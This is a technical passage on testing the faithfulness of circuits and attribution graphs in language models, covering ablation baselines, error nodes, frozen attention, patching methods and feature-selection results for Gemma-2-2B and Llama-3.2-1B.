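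A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, had more than twice the full model's normalised logit difference. Those circuits must have a CMD of at least 1.43, because the average distance from 1 cannot be smaller than the average's distance from 1. Yet the ensemble's CMD on this task is 0.03. The scores in the two tables must therefore come from different sets of circuits found by the same method. Presumably one set was chosen by favouring edges with positive effects and the other by ranking edges by the absolute size of their effects.

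EAP-IG is still the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits. Newer competitors include RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients, and JuntaLearner, which learns a ranking by patching whole sets of heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who developed JuntaLearner, report that on the benchmark's public test data it beat the released circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method, on CMD and on their own kill and net scores.

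## How can these tests be run on a pruned attribution graph?

A tester can switch off an attention head directly because it is part of the model. A transcoder feature belongs to a second network that imitates the model's MLPs, so switching it off means changing an MLP's output by the feature's contribution to the transcoder's output. The tester must choose which version of the model to run, how to handle the part of the MLP output that no feature explains, and which later components can change in response. Two researchers testing the same pruned graph with the same ablation baseline can therefore get different scores.

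### How Anthropic measured sufficiency

Ameisen and colleagues define sufficiency as the extent to which their pruned attribution graphs are enough to explain the model's behaviour. Their "hard" measure is how often the full replacement model, run without error terms or frozen attention, gives the same most likely next token as the original model. They call it hard because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the output. Their "softer" measures are the two graph scores.

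The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model reached 50% on this test. Excluding easy prompts probably lowers the figure. It also doesn't mean that half of the behaviour survives, because each prompt counts only as a match or a miss, and a replacement model can lose most of the logit difference and still rank the right token first. The test uses every feature in the dictionary, without pruning, so a match shows that the transcoder as a whole can reproduce the output. It doesn't show whether the few dozen nodes of a pruned graph can.

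Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure the sufficiency of their displayed subgraphs because these often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as the features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. This reason is fair if the tester sets everything outside the subgraph to zero. A model that no longer represents the prompt as arithmetic will probably fail to add 36 and 59, and the tester would learn little from that failure about the displayed paths for the ones digit and the rough size of the sum.

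But that reason doesn't apply to the pruned graph, since the pruning algorithm keeps a boring feature whenever its influence is high enough. It also depends on the ablation baseline. If the tester takes replacement values from another addition prompt, such as "calc: 21+47=", the features for arithmetic should have nearly the same values on both prompts, and ablating them should change little. Ameisen and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, taking a family of prompts and disregarding the features that appear in all of them. As the Merkel and Biden prompts illustrated, a test of this kind covers only what differs between the prompts. A simpler remedy would be to score the displayed subgraph twice, with and without the boring features added back. Readers could then see how much of the shortfall those features explain.

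### Which model to run

For a per-layer transcoder, one can write an MLP's output y at one token position of the prompt as

y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and e is the error term (the transcoder's constant bias can go into e). There are three models in which to ablate a feature.

The tester subtracts aᵢdᵢ from the MLP's output in the original model and lets the remaining layers run. The later MLPs are the model's own, so the result shows how the model itself responds.

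In the local replacement model, everything after the ablation is linear except the features' activation functions. If a feature receives inputs of 3 and 2 and the tester removes the source of the 3, its pre-activation falls from 5 to 2, as the edge predicts. Such a test can reveal what pruning has lost, because any gap between the pruned and unpruned graphs must come from the dropped nodes and edges. It can't reveal that the transcoder computes something differently from the MLP.

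The full replacement model has no error terms, so the inputs to each layer drift away from those the transcoder was trained on. A low score in this model may therefore be due to the transcoder rather than the choice of features.

*DifFRACT* argues for running the tests in the original model, because a graph can be consistent with the local replacement model and still mispredict the original. Its experiment on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] ablated 30 features from each graph, one at a time, in the original model and compared the change in each of the other 29 with the predicted influence, giving 870 pairs per graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models more directly by applying the same perturbation to both, with attention frozen in both. One layer after the perturbation, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions),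 but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. An ablation in the local replacement model is therefore a poor guide to effects many layers later in the original.

### Whether to keep the error nodes

In a keep-only test, the tester ablates every feature outside the pruned graph. The MLP's output then becomes the sum of aᵢdᵢ over the kept features, plus e if the error nodes are also kept.

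Keeping the error nodes can make a graph look better than it is. Their values come from a run on the clean prompt, so they may carry information that leads to the answer but that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, which the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the features behind the refusal come from. A keep-only test that retained those error nodes might well preserve the refusal, even though the graph doesn't explain the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

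Removing all the error nodes also has a drawback, because the later layers then run on unfamiliar inputs, as in the full replacement model. It seems best to report scores both with and without the error nodes, since the gap between them shows how much the result depends on unexplained parts of the model. In a removal test, any behaviour that the error nodes sustain makes the graph's features look less necessary.

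The graph scores count the output of pruned features as part of the error nodes. This is the strict choice for a score, because errors count against the graph. But if a keep-only test did the same and then kept the error nodes, it would ablate nothing, and any graph would score 100%.

### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues show what this can miss with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which should continue with "Sally". Transformers typically solve such prompts with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Here, the head attends to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". But the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains only direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to the "Sally" logit and to features that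 promote it, so it doesn't explain how the model picked that word from the prompt.

An ablation test with frozen attention has the same gap. Suppose a tester keeps the "Sally" features and ablates the features at both occurrences of "Aunt". The frozen heads still copy from "Sally" as in the clean run, so the graph passes the keep-only test. If the tester ablates only the "Aunt" features, the output barely changes, so those features look unnecessary. Both results could reverse if attention were recomputed, to the extent that the heads match the two occurrences through these features rather than the token embeddings, which the ablation leaves in place.

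The same problem arises when the missing step is harder to guess. Asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers and showed through interventions that these features play a crucial role. They conclude that the behaviour depends on how the model forms its attention patterns.

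They nevertheless hold attention fixed in their own perturbation experiments, as others have. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports tests that set features to zero with frozen attention, and describes this as "isolating the MLP pathway". The description is accurate, but in such tests a feature that matters only because it directs attention will appear to have no effect.

Freezing attention also makes part of the test's result predictable. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inhibiting A with attention frozen is nearly certain to lower B, because the link from A to B is a fixed linear weight. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C and the token's logit also fall.

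Recomputing attention is more realistic than freezing it, but the result is harder to interpret. If a pruned graph fails the keep-only test with recomputed attention, it may be missing something it could never have included. Running the test both ways helps show whether this is the cause. A graph that passes with frozen attention but fails with recomputed attention probably describes what information moves to the output but omits whatever directs the attention.

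### Cross-layer features and double counting

A per-layer feature writes to one MLP's output, so the tester subtracts its contribution there and runs the rest of the model. A cross-layer feature writes to many MLP outputs, and subtracting its contribution from each of them during the run can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a layer 1 feature's decoders add one unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and one unit at layer 3. In the original model, the unit at layer 3 may exist only because the MLP there responds to the unit from layer 2. If so, subtracting one unit at layer 2 already lowers the layer 3 MLP's output by one unit. Subtracting the decoder's unit at layer 3 as well removes two units there, although the feature contributed only one. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

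Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate what every MLP output in that range should be after the change, and clamp the MLPs to those values. The model runs freely only after the last layer of the range. In the example, the layer 3 output becomes its clean value minus one, as it should. But no feature inside the range can respond to the ablation, so the result depends on where the range ends. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through other features in layer 13 and above. If the range ends too late, those later features can't change, and the measured effect shrinks.

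For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues picked the final layer that produced the largest drop in the logit. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group can affect the output, but it favors large effects and would overstate necessity if used as a removal test. In another experiment, they ablated the features of 20 graphs one at a time, each over its own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary.

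Their alternative is iterative patching, which recomputes the features in the range layer by layer, so that each ablation can affect later features. It captures all the effects of an ablation, at least in the replacement model, but errors build up because the transcoder encodes and decodes repeatedly. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in circuit-tracer, so the library's default test differs from the main one in Anthropic's paper. The library also offers constrained patching and a version that measures only direct effects.

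Hanna and colleagues use constrained patching in their Dallas and Texas example, over layers 16 to 21, which they chose so that all the changed features would have an effect. They multiplied the "Texas" features in Gemma-2-2B by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their value on a prompt about Oakland. The top answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This goes well beyond ablation, because it pushes the "Texas" features far past zero. Ameisen and colleagues also use negative multiples, since setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output meaningfully. These experiments show that the features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model relied on those features without the intervention.

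### Features that were not active

A recomputed run can also activate features that the graph doesn't contain. Attribution graphs include only active features by default, but a feature may be inactive because another one suppresses it. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". If a tester ablates the features for the known name, the "can't answer" features may become active and change the output.

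How to treat a newly active feature depends on the test. In a keep-only test, the feature lies outside the circuit, so the tester should hold it at the ablation baseline like any other outside feature. In a removal test, the new activity is part of the model's response, so the tester should allow it. Holding inactive features at zero in a removal test keeps any backup mechanism off and makes the graph look more necessary than it is.

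### Running a keep-only test on a whole graph

Constrained patching doesn't suit a keep-only test of a whole graph, because the ablated features lie in nearly every layer. A range that covers them all clamps every MLP in the model. The kept features then retain their clean values even when the tester has ablated everything that feeds them. Suppose that pruning had wrongly dropped the "Dallas" features but kept the "Texas" features that depend on them. With all MLPs clamped, the "Texas" features would stay fully active and the answer "Austin" would survive. The test has to recompute the features if it is to detect the missing step:

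1. Run the original model on the prompt, and store the attention patterns, the denominators of the normalisation steps and the error terms.
2. Run the prompt again from the first layer. At each MLP, give the transcoder the current residual stream to get new feature activations.
3. Set every feature outside the pruned graph to the ablation baseline, including any that were inactive in the first run. Leave the kept features at their new values.
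4. Decode the features, add the stored error term (or leave it out), and use the result as the MLP's output.
5. Compare the final logit difference with those of the full model and the empty circuit.

Double counting doesn't occur here, even with cross-layer features, because the transcoder replaces the MLPs and no real MLP responds a second time. Step 1 also lets the tester choose whether to freeze attention in the second run.

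A removal test works better with the original MLPs, because it measures what the rest of the model can do without the graph's features. With per-layer transcoders, the tester runs each original MLP and subtracts the graph features' outputs from its output, using recomputed activations. If earlier ablations have already weakened a feature, using its clean activation would subtract more than the feature now contributes.

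### Nodes or edges, one prompt or many

Ablating nodes tests only part of a pruned graph. Pruning removes edges as well as nodes, but a node test lets the kept features influence each other through all of their connections, including those that pruning removed. Testing the edges as well requires computing each feature's input from its kept edges alone. This is easy in the local replacement model, where the input is a sum of edges, but awkward in the original model, where the features at one position and layer all read the same residual stream and each would need its own edited copy.

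Patching studies ablate edges more routinely. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both kinds of test on edges ranked by EAP-IG. The keep-only test retained the top k edges and gave all others their values from a contrast prompt, while the removal test replaced only the top k. Replacing 20 edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested (GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B), although the circuits that sufficed for the task were often large. A small set of edges may therefore be necessary but far from sufficient.

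An attribution graph describes one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace rather than a general algorithm. Testing the graph on that prompt alone gives one score and no indication of how typical it is. One way to use more prompts is to build a graph for each, test it on its own prompt and average the scores. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) did this for cross-layer transcoder features in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*. On 2,000 indirect-object prompts, they kept only the 50 to 800 highest-scoring features of each prompt, with a corrupted prompt as the baseline. In Gemma-2-2B with 50 features per prompt, the standard deviation of the faithfulness scores exceeded their mean, so the score from any single prompt would have meant little. Because each prompt has its own circuit, the average score evaluates the method for choosing features.

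Features are often too specific for researchers to test one fixed set on many prompts, as they do with circuits of attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A set of features taken from one of these graphs could fail on the other eleven prompts even if the model handled all twelve similarly. Grouping similar features by hand would help, though the score would then depend on the grouping.

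### A five-node example

A small graph shows what these choices do to the numbers. Suppose that four features and one error node feed the output directly and have no effect on one another. Their contributions to the logit difference are:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E (error) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +4 | +1 | +3 | −3 | +1 | 6 |

One researcher proposes the circuit {A, B} and another proposes {A, C, D}. A ranking by influence would favour the second because it ignores signs. The results with zero ablation are below, with percentages given as shares of the full model's 6.

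| Circuit | Keep-only, E kept | Keep-only, E ablated | Removal, E kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 6 (100%) | 5 (83%) | 1 (17%) |
| {A, C, D} | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) | 2 (33%) |

The smaller circuit, {A, B}, does better on every test. Keeping the error node raises each keep-only score by 17 percentage points, so {A, C, D} with the error node ties with {A, B} without it. A reader comparing scores from two papers could easily mistake this difference in method for a difference between circuits.

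{A, B} also passes subset completeness exactly. Here K is the part of the circuit that the tester ablates in both the circuit and the full model, and E stays in place throughout:

| K | Circuit without K | Full model without K |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| {A} | 2 | 2 |
| {B} | 5 | 5 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |

The two columns agree because the contributions of C and D, the nodes missing from the circuit {A, B}, sum to zero. When contributions add, the gap between circuit and model equals the sum of the contributions the circuit omits, whatever K is. For {A, C, D} the gap is always 1, the contribution of B. Subset completeness therefore gives no information beyond the keep-only test in this graph. {A, B} passes all the tests despite omitting the second and third largest features, and it would fail on any prompt where C and D no longer cancelled. These scores are for zero ablation, and other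 baselines change them.

The effects of real features don't simply add up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effect measured by activation patching in a transformer combines the effect that runs through the patched component with an interaction term that depends on the state of the rest of the model. The five-node graph sets the interaction term to zero.

Chen, He and Mesgarani measured such interactions between pairs of features. Their synergy score is the effect of two features together minus the effects of each alone. It would be 0 for every pair in the five-node graph. A and B, for example, give 5 together and 4 and 1 separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, a feature for words beginning with "J" had a synergy of about +0.16 with a feature for given names and about −0.38 with a feature for "Jacob", which suggests that the "J" and "Jacob" features partly duplicate each other.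 They also found that replacing one feature at a time often had no measurable effect. Only about 185 of the roughly 5,200 features active on a prompt in Gemma-2-2B had an effect on their own, as did about 255 of 4,200 in Llama. They attribute this to redundancy and compensation among features. Ablating features one at a time will therefore make most of them seem unnecessary, even if they matter together.

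## How much behaviour survives when only the selected features are kept?

How much behaviour survives depends mainly on how many features the researcher keeps. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the 50 highest-ranked features per prompt recover about 30% of the logit difference, and the top 800 recover about 76%. In a much smaller model choosing between verb forms, fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the behaviour, though under easier test conditions.

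### Verb agreement in a six-layer model

Marks and colleagues ran their keep-only tests on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each attention output, MLP output and residual-stream state. Every feature, and every reconstruction error, was a possible node at each token position. The model had to choose the right verb form in four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
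|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

To choose the nodes, they paired each sentence with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each node, they estimated how much the log-probability difference between the two verbs would change if the node took its value from the other sentence. The estimate averages gradients over ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold to get circuits of different sizes.

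They then tested the circuits on held-out sentences, setting every node outside the circuit to its average value at that token position and scoring the result by normalised faithfulness. They measured from layer 2, counting from 0, because early components mostly handle specific words and the held-out sentences contained different ones. This makes the test easier to pass, since the circuit doesn't have to account for how the model first represents the words.

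Averaged over the four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. The same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. In the removal test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds.

Both comparisons somewhat favour the features. An error node counts as one node but holds a vector of 512 numbers, so a circuit of 100 nodes that includes some errors can carry far more information than 100 neurons. The definition of a neuron also matters. Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of an attention output, MLP output or residual-stream state as a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on the same agreement benchmark. Controlling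 a behaviour is different from recovering half of it in a keep-only test, but the result suggests that neurons are a better unit than one would conclude from the figure of 1,500.

Another useful control would be to run the keep-only test on a poorly trained dictionary, which would show how much of a circuit's score depends on having learned good features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values. These score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

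The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail, for agreement across a relative clause, is much less faithful than their curves might suggest. They set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes they had to label manageable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. This doesn't contradict the curves, which average over four sentence types, while this circuit covers only one. In the circuit, some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs, while others carry that information past the relative clause. This account may well be right, but it explains only about a fifth of the behaviour, and the rest comes from nodes that the figure leaves out.

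A better selection method can reduce the number of nodes needed. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a research post, describes learning a binary mask over autoencoder features to select which ones to keep. On tasks that include verb agreement and spotting errors in dictionary keys, it reports smaller circuits and better recovery of the logit difference than thresholding by estimated effect. This is expected because the mask is trained to maintain task performance, which is close to what the keep-only test measures. As with the mask-learning methods described earlier, the smallest mask may keep only one of two interchangeable features.

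### What the error nodes contribute

Because errors carry so much information, Marks and colleagues repeated the keep-only test twice, once with all error nodes removed and once with only those for attention and MLP outputs removed. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the score that even large circuits could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

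Their measurements of the autoencoders point the same way. They replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction and recorded the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

| Activation replaced | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

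The residual-stream autoencoders explain about as much variance as the others, yet replacing the residual stream degrades performance several times more. This is probably because an error in an MLP output affects only one contribution to the running sum, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far at that position.

Transcoder graphs have error nodes only for the MLPs, so the milder result is more relevant to them, but it may not carry over to large models. The errors in Pythia-70M made up between 1% and 15% of the variance, whereas the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%.

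An experiment on a larger model helps to explain why removing errors does so much harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, studies agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, using Google's public autoencoders. Ablating the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers restored it fully. The errors therefore seem to matter because those later features depend on them. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate forms of features that the model builds up over several layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer would miss. An attempt to test this with a dictionary trained across layers stalled during training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

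If this is right, the result of a test without errors depends heavily on whether kept features are held at their clean values or recomputed, because these later features can switch off only if they are recomputed.

### Scoring a subgraph without ablating it

Before attribution graphs existed in their current form, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested subgraphs made partly of transcoder features in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They worked on GPT-2 small, with transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's activation is a linear function of earlier activations, passed through a ReLU. They first removed all the error nodes, since nobody can interpret them, then pruned the remaining nodes using a method they call hierarchical attribution.

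A node's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The usual method computes every node's score in one backward pass and then deletes the nodes that score below a threshold. Hierarchical attribution deletes nodes during the backward pass by setting a node's gradient to zero as soon as its score falls below the threshold. Earlier nodes then get no credit for effects that run through the deleted node.

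Suppose feature P affects the output only through ten later features, each of which has a score of 0.05 and takes all its input from P. P then has a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the usual method keeps P but deletes the ten later features, so P stays in the circuit with no route to the output. Hierarchical attribution deletes the ten features first, which reduces P's score to zero, and then deletes P too. This makes better use of a fixed number of nodes, but both methods miss the 0.5 that reaches the output through many weak routes.

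Ge and colleagues evaluate a subgraph by adding up the attribution scores of its leaf nodes, the nodes without inputs. They prove that in a linear graph this sum equals the value of the output. Across 20 indirect-object prompts and 30 threshold settings, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the logit than the usual method did with the same number of nodes.

This evaluation needs no ablated run. Ge and colleagues count that as an advantage because backup components cannot distort the result, but a keep-only test already ablates any backups outside the circuit. Unlike a real ablation, their shortcut also misses that a feature may switch off when it loses some of its inputs. For example, a feature that receives +2 from one kept feature, −3 from another and +2 from an error node has an activation of 1. Without the error node, its input is −1 and the ReLU sets it to zero, but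 adding up attributions still treats the feature as active and passes on a value of −1. The sum therefore describes the graph with every feature's on-off state fixed, which makes it more like a graph score than an ablation test.

The pruning rule also favours features that support the answer. It keeps only nodes whose scores exceed a positive threshold, so it deletes every node that lowers the output on balance. A circuit chosen this way can produce a higher logit than the full model, as happened when Wang and colleagues removed the negative name mover heads from their circuit.

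Ge and colleagues also found that a small change to the prompt can change the features involved. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" should be completed with "Mary", as should the version that begins "When John and Mary". Both prompts use the same attention heads, but their circuits contain completely different features. The model marks "Mary" as the second of two linked names when it follows "and", and as a likely main topic of the text when it comes first. Features chosen from one version would probably fail on the other, even though one circuit of attention heads could work for both.

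### Choosing cross-layer transcoder features by patching

Chen, He and Mesgarani avoid this problem by choosing features separately for each prompt. They used public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B (426,000 features) and Llama-3.2-1B (524,000 features), and tested them on the indirect-object prompts and on completing the documentation text inside a Python function. They wanted to find the important features first because using a language model to write and check a description of each feature costs money.

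Their selection method, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), scores each feature at each token position in four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, and record the activation of every feature on both.
2. Subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one to get the difference Δa.
3. Multiply Δa by the vector that the feature writes to each later site in the model.
4. Take the dot product of each result with the gradient of the task metric at that site, and add up the products.

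In symbols, for feature f at position t,

S(f, t) = Σₛ (Δa(f, t) × W(f, s)) · ∇L(s, t)

where W(f, s) is the vector that the feature writes to site s, and ∇L(s, t) is the gradient of the metric L there. If a feature has an activation of 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, Δa is 2. Suppose it writes to two sites, and each unit of activation raises the metric by 0.4 through the first and lowers it by 0.1 through the second. Its score is then 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6. A feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, whatever it does for the answer.

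FAP keeps the K features with the largest absolute scores. A feature counts toward K once for each position where it is kept. Computing the scores takes one forward and backward pass, whereas patching each feature separately takes more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt.

Scoring features one at a time can miss pairs that matter only together, so Chen, He and Mesgarani add a second stage, FAP-Synergy. It measures the synergy between features close to the cut-off and features already safely in the circuit. Synergy is what two features recover together minus the sum of what each recovers alone. Of the logic gates described earlier, an AND gate has a synergy of 1, because neither feature recovers anything alone and the two together recover 1. An OR gate has a synergy of −1, because each feature alone recovers 1 and so do both together. An ADDER gate has a synergy of 0.

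For each feature near the cut-off, the method samples eight partners from the core of the circuit and takes the feature's median synergy with them. It divides this by the partners' median individual effect and sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to the feature's standardised FAP score. Setting negative values to zero is sensible because penalising redundancy would push backup features out of the circuit.

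In Llama-3.2-1B, this stage rescued the "J" feature described earlier, which had fallen just below the cut-off on its FAP score.

### Results for 50 to 800 features

Chen, He and Mesgarani compared five ways of choosing features. Besides FAP and FAP-Synergy, they tested a version of relevance patching (RelP), which uses propagation rules in place of ordinary gradients. Of the other two methods, one ranks features by the size of their activation, and the other by the measured effect of patching each feature separately.

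They used two measures. The first is normalised faithfulness, with the fully corrupted run as the zero point. Its average values on the indirect-object task were:

| Features kept per prompt | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, RelP | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, FAP | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, FAP-Synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
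| Gemma-2-2B, RelP | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FAP | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FAP-Synergy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Recovering three quarters of the logit difference took about 19% of the features active on an average prompt in Llama and about 8% in Gemma. With 50 features, roughly the size of graph a person can read, about two thirds of the logit difference was missing in both models.

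The scores behind these averages vary widely between prompts. In Gemma with 800 features, FAP had a mean score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.52. Part of this spread may come from the formula, because the score becomes unstable on any prompt where the full model and the corrupted run have similar logit differences.

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at the last token, which compares the full next-token distribution of the original model with that of the replacement model restricted to the kept features. A value of 0 means that the two are identical. If the original model put all its probability on one token, a divergence of 1.33 would mean that the restricted model gave that token 26%, and 0.22 would mean 80%. On the indirect-object task, the results were:

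| Features kept per prompt | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, single-feature patching | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
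| Gemma-2-2B, FAP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RelP | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, single-feature patching | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, activation size | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The documentation task gave a similar pattern. As the circuit grew from 50 to 800 features, FAP's divergence fell from 0.78 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.41 to 0.12 in Gemma.

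The two measures can rank methods differently. With 50 features in Llama, FAP and RelP have nearly the same divergence, but FAP's faithfulness is almost twice as high. The logit difference compares only two names, while the divergence covers every possible next token. Neither number can be fully interpreted without knowing what happens to the error terms, which the measures' definitions don't specify.

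FAP, FAP-Synergy and RelP converge at about 400 features. Chen, He and Mesgarani explain that a circuit of that size includes most of the important features whichever method one uses, so the exact ranking near the cut-off no longer matters. But convergence doesn't mean the circuit is sufficient, since at 400 features in Llama all three methods recover less than 60% of the logit difference.

The synergy stage helps only with small circuits. With 50 features, it matches the divergence that plain FAP reaches with 75, which Chen, He and Mesgarani describe as cutting the work of interpreting features by one third. With 100 features, the gain almost disappears. When they tuned the method at that size on 500 separate prompts, the best setting lowered the average divergence by only 0.001, from 1.140.

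Small circuits can also lose meaningful features without an obvious sign in the scores. For example, a feature that detects two names joined by "and" is active on a prompt that begins "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument". FAP keeps this feature in a circuit of 100 features but drops it from a circuit of 50. But larger circuits are harder to explain. Chen, He and Mesgarani measured whether a language model, given only a feature's description, could write texts that activate the feature. On the documentation task, the average score for FAP's features fell from 0.73 to 0.63 in Llama and from 0.77 to 0.62 in Gemma as the circuit grew from 50 to 100 features.

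As a control, they also drew features at random from those active on the prompt, and needed about 4,000 to match the divergence that FAP reached with 100. They conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant, but the control shows only that random selection works badly. In Llama, 4,000 is nearly the whole active set of about 4,190, and a random draw of that size would contain about 764 of FAP's best 800 features on average. Those 800 alone bring the divergence down to 0.22, yet the random draw gets no lower than about 1.13. It seems that losing a few dozen important features does a lot of damage, even when thousands of others remain.

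### What single-feature patching misses

Patching each feature separately is the most direct way to measure its effect, and it works well in small circuits. With 50 features in Gemma, it had the lowest divergence of all five methods, though only by 0.01. Adding more features hardly improved it. In Llama, going from 50 to 800 features lowered its divergence only from 1.26 to 1.13.

This is because only about 255 active features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measurable effect by themselves. After selecting these, the method has nothing to rank the remaining features by, so it picks them at random.

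The features that had zero effect when patched alone still matter. On the average prompt, a circuit of 400 features chosen by single-feature patching should include every feature that had any effect alone. Its divergence in Llama is still 1.19, compared with 0.53 for 400 features chosen by FAP. FAP's advantage must therefore come largely from features that had no effect alone. The same holds in Gemma, where the divergences are 0.72 and 0.30.

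Redundancy and compensation may not fully explain the zeros. If two features are perfect substitutes, as in the toy OR gate, the gradient on the clean prompt is also zero, so a gradient method would miss them too. FAP's success therefore suggests that many of these features have small effects that add up but are too small to detect one at a time. Redundancy could still explain the result if FAP's gradients come from the corrupted run, where restoring either substitute would have an effect.

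In circuit discovery, measuring each node exactly can produce a worse circuit than measuring it approximately. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that exact patching of edges was not reliably better than gradient estimates. A researcher who deletes every feature with no individual effect risks discarding hundreds that matter together.

### Graphs pruned by influence

None of these keep-only results comes from a graph pruned by the standard influence rule. Marks and colleagues, Ge and colleagues, and Chen, He and Mesgarani chose nodes by their estimated effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement model with every feature in the dictionary, and evaluated their pruned graphs with the two graph scores.

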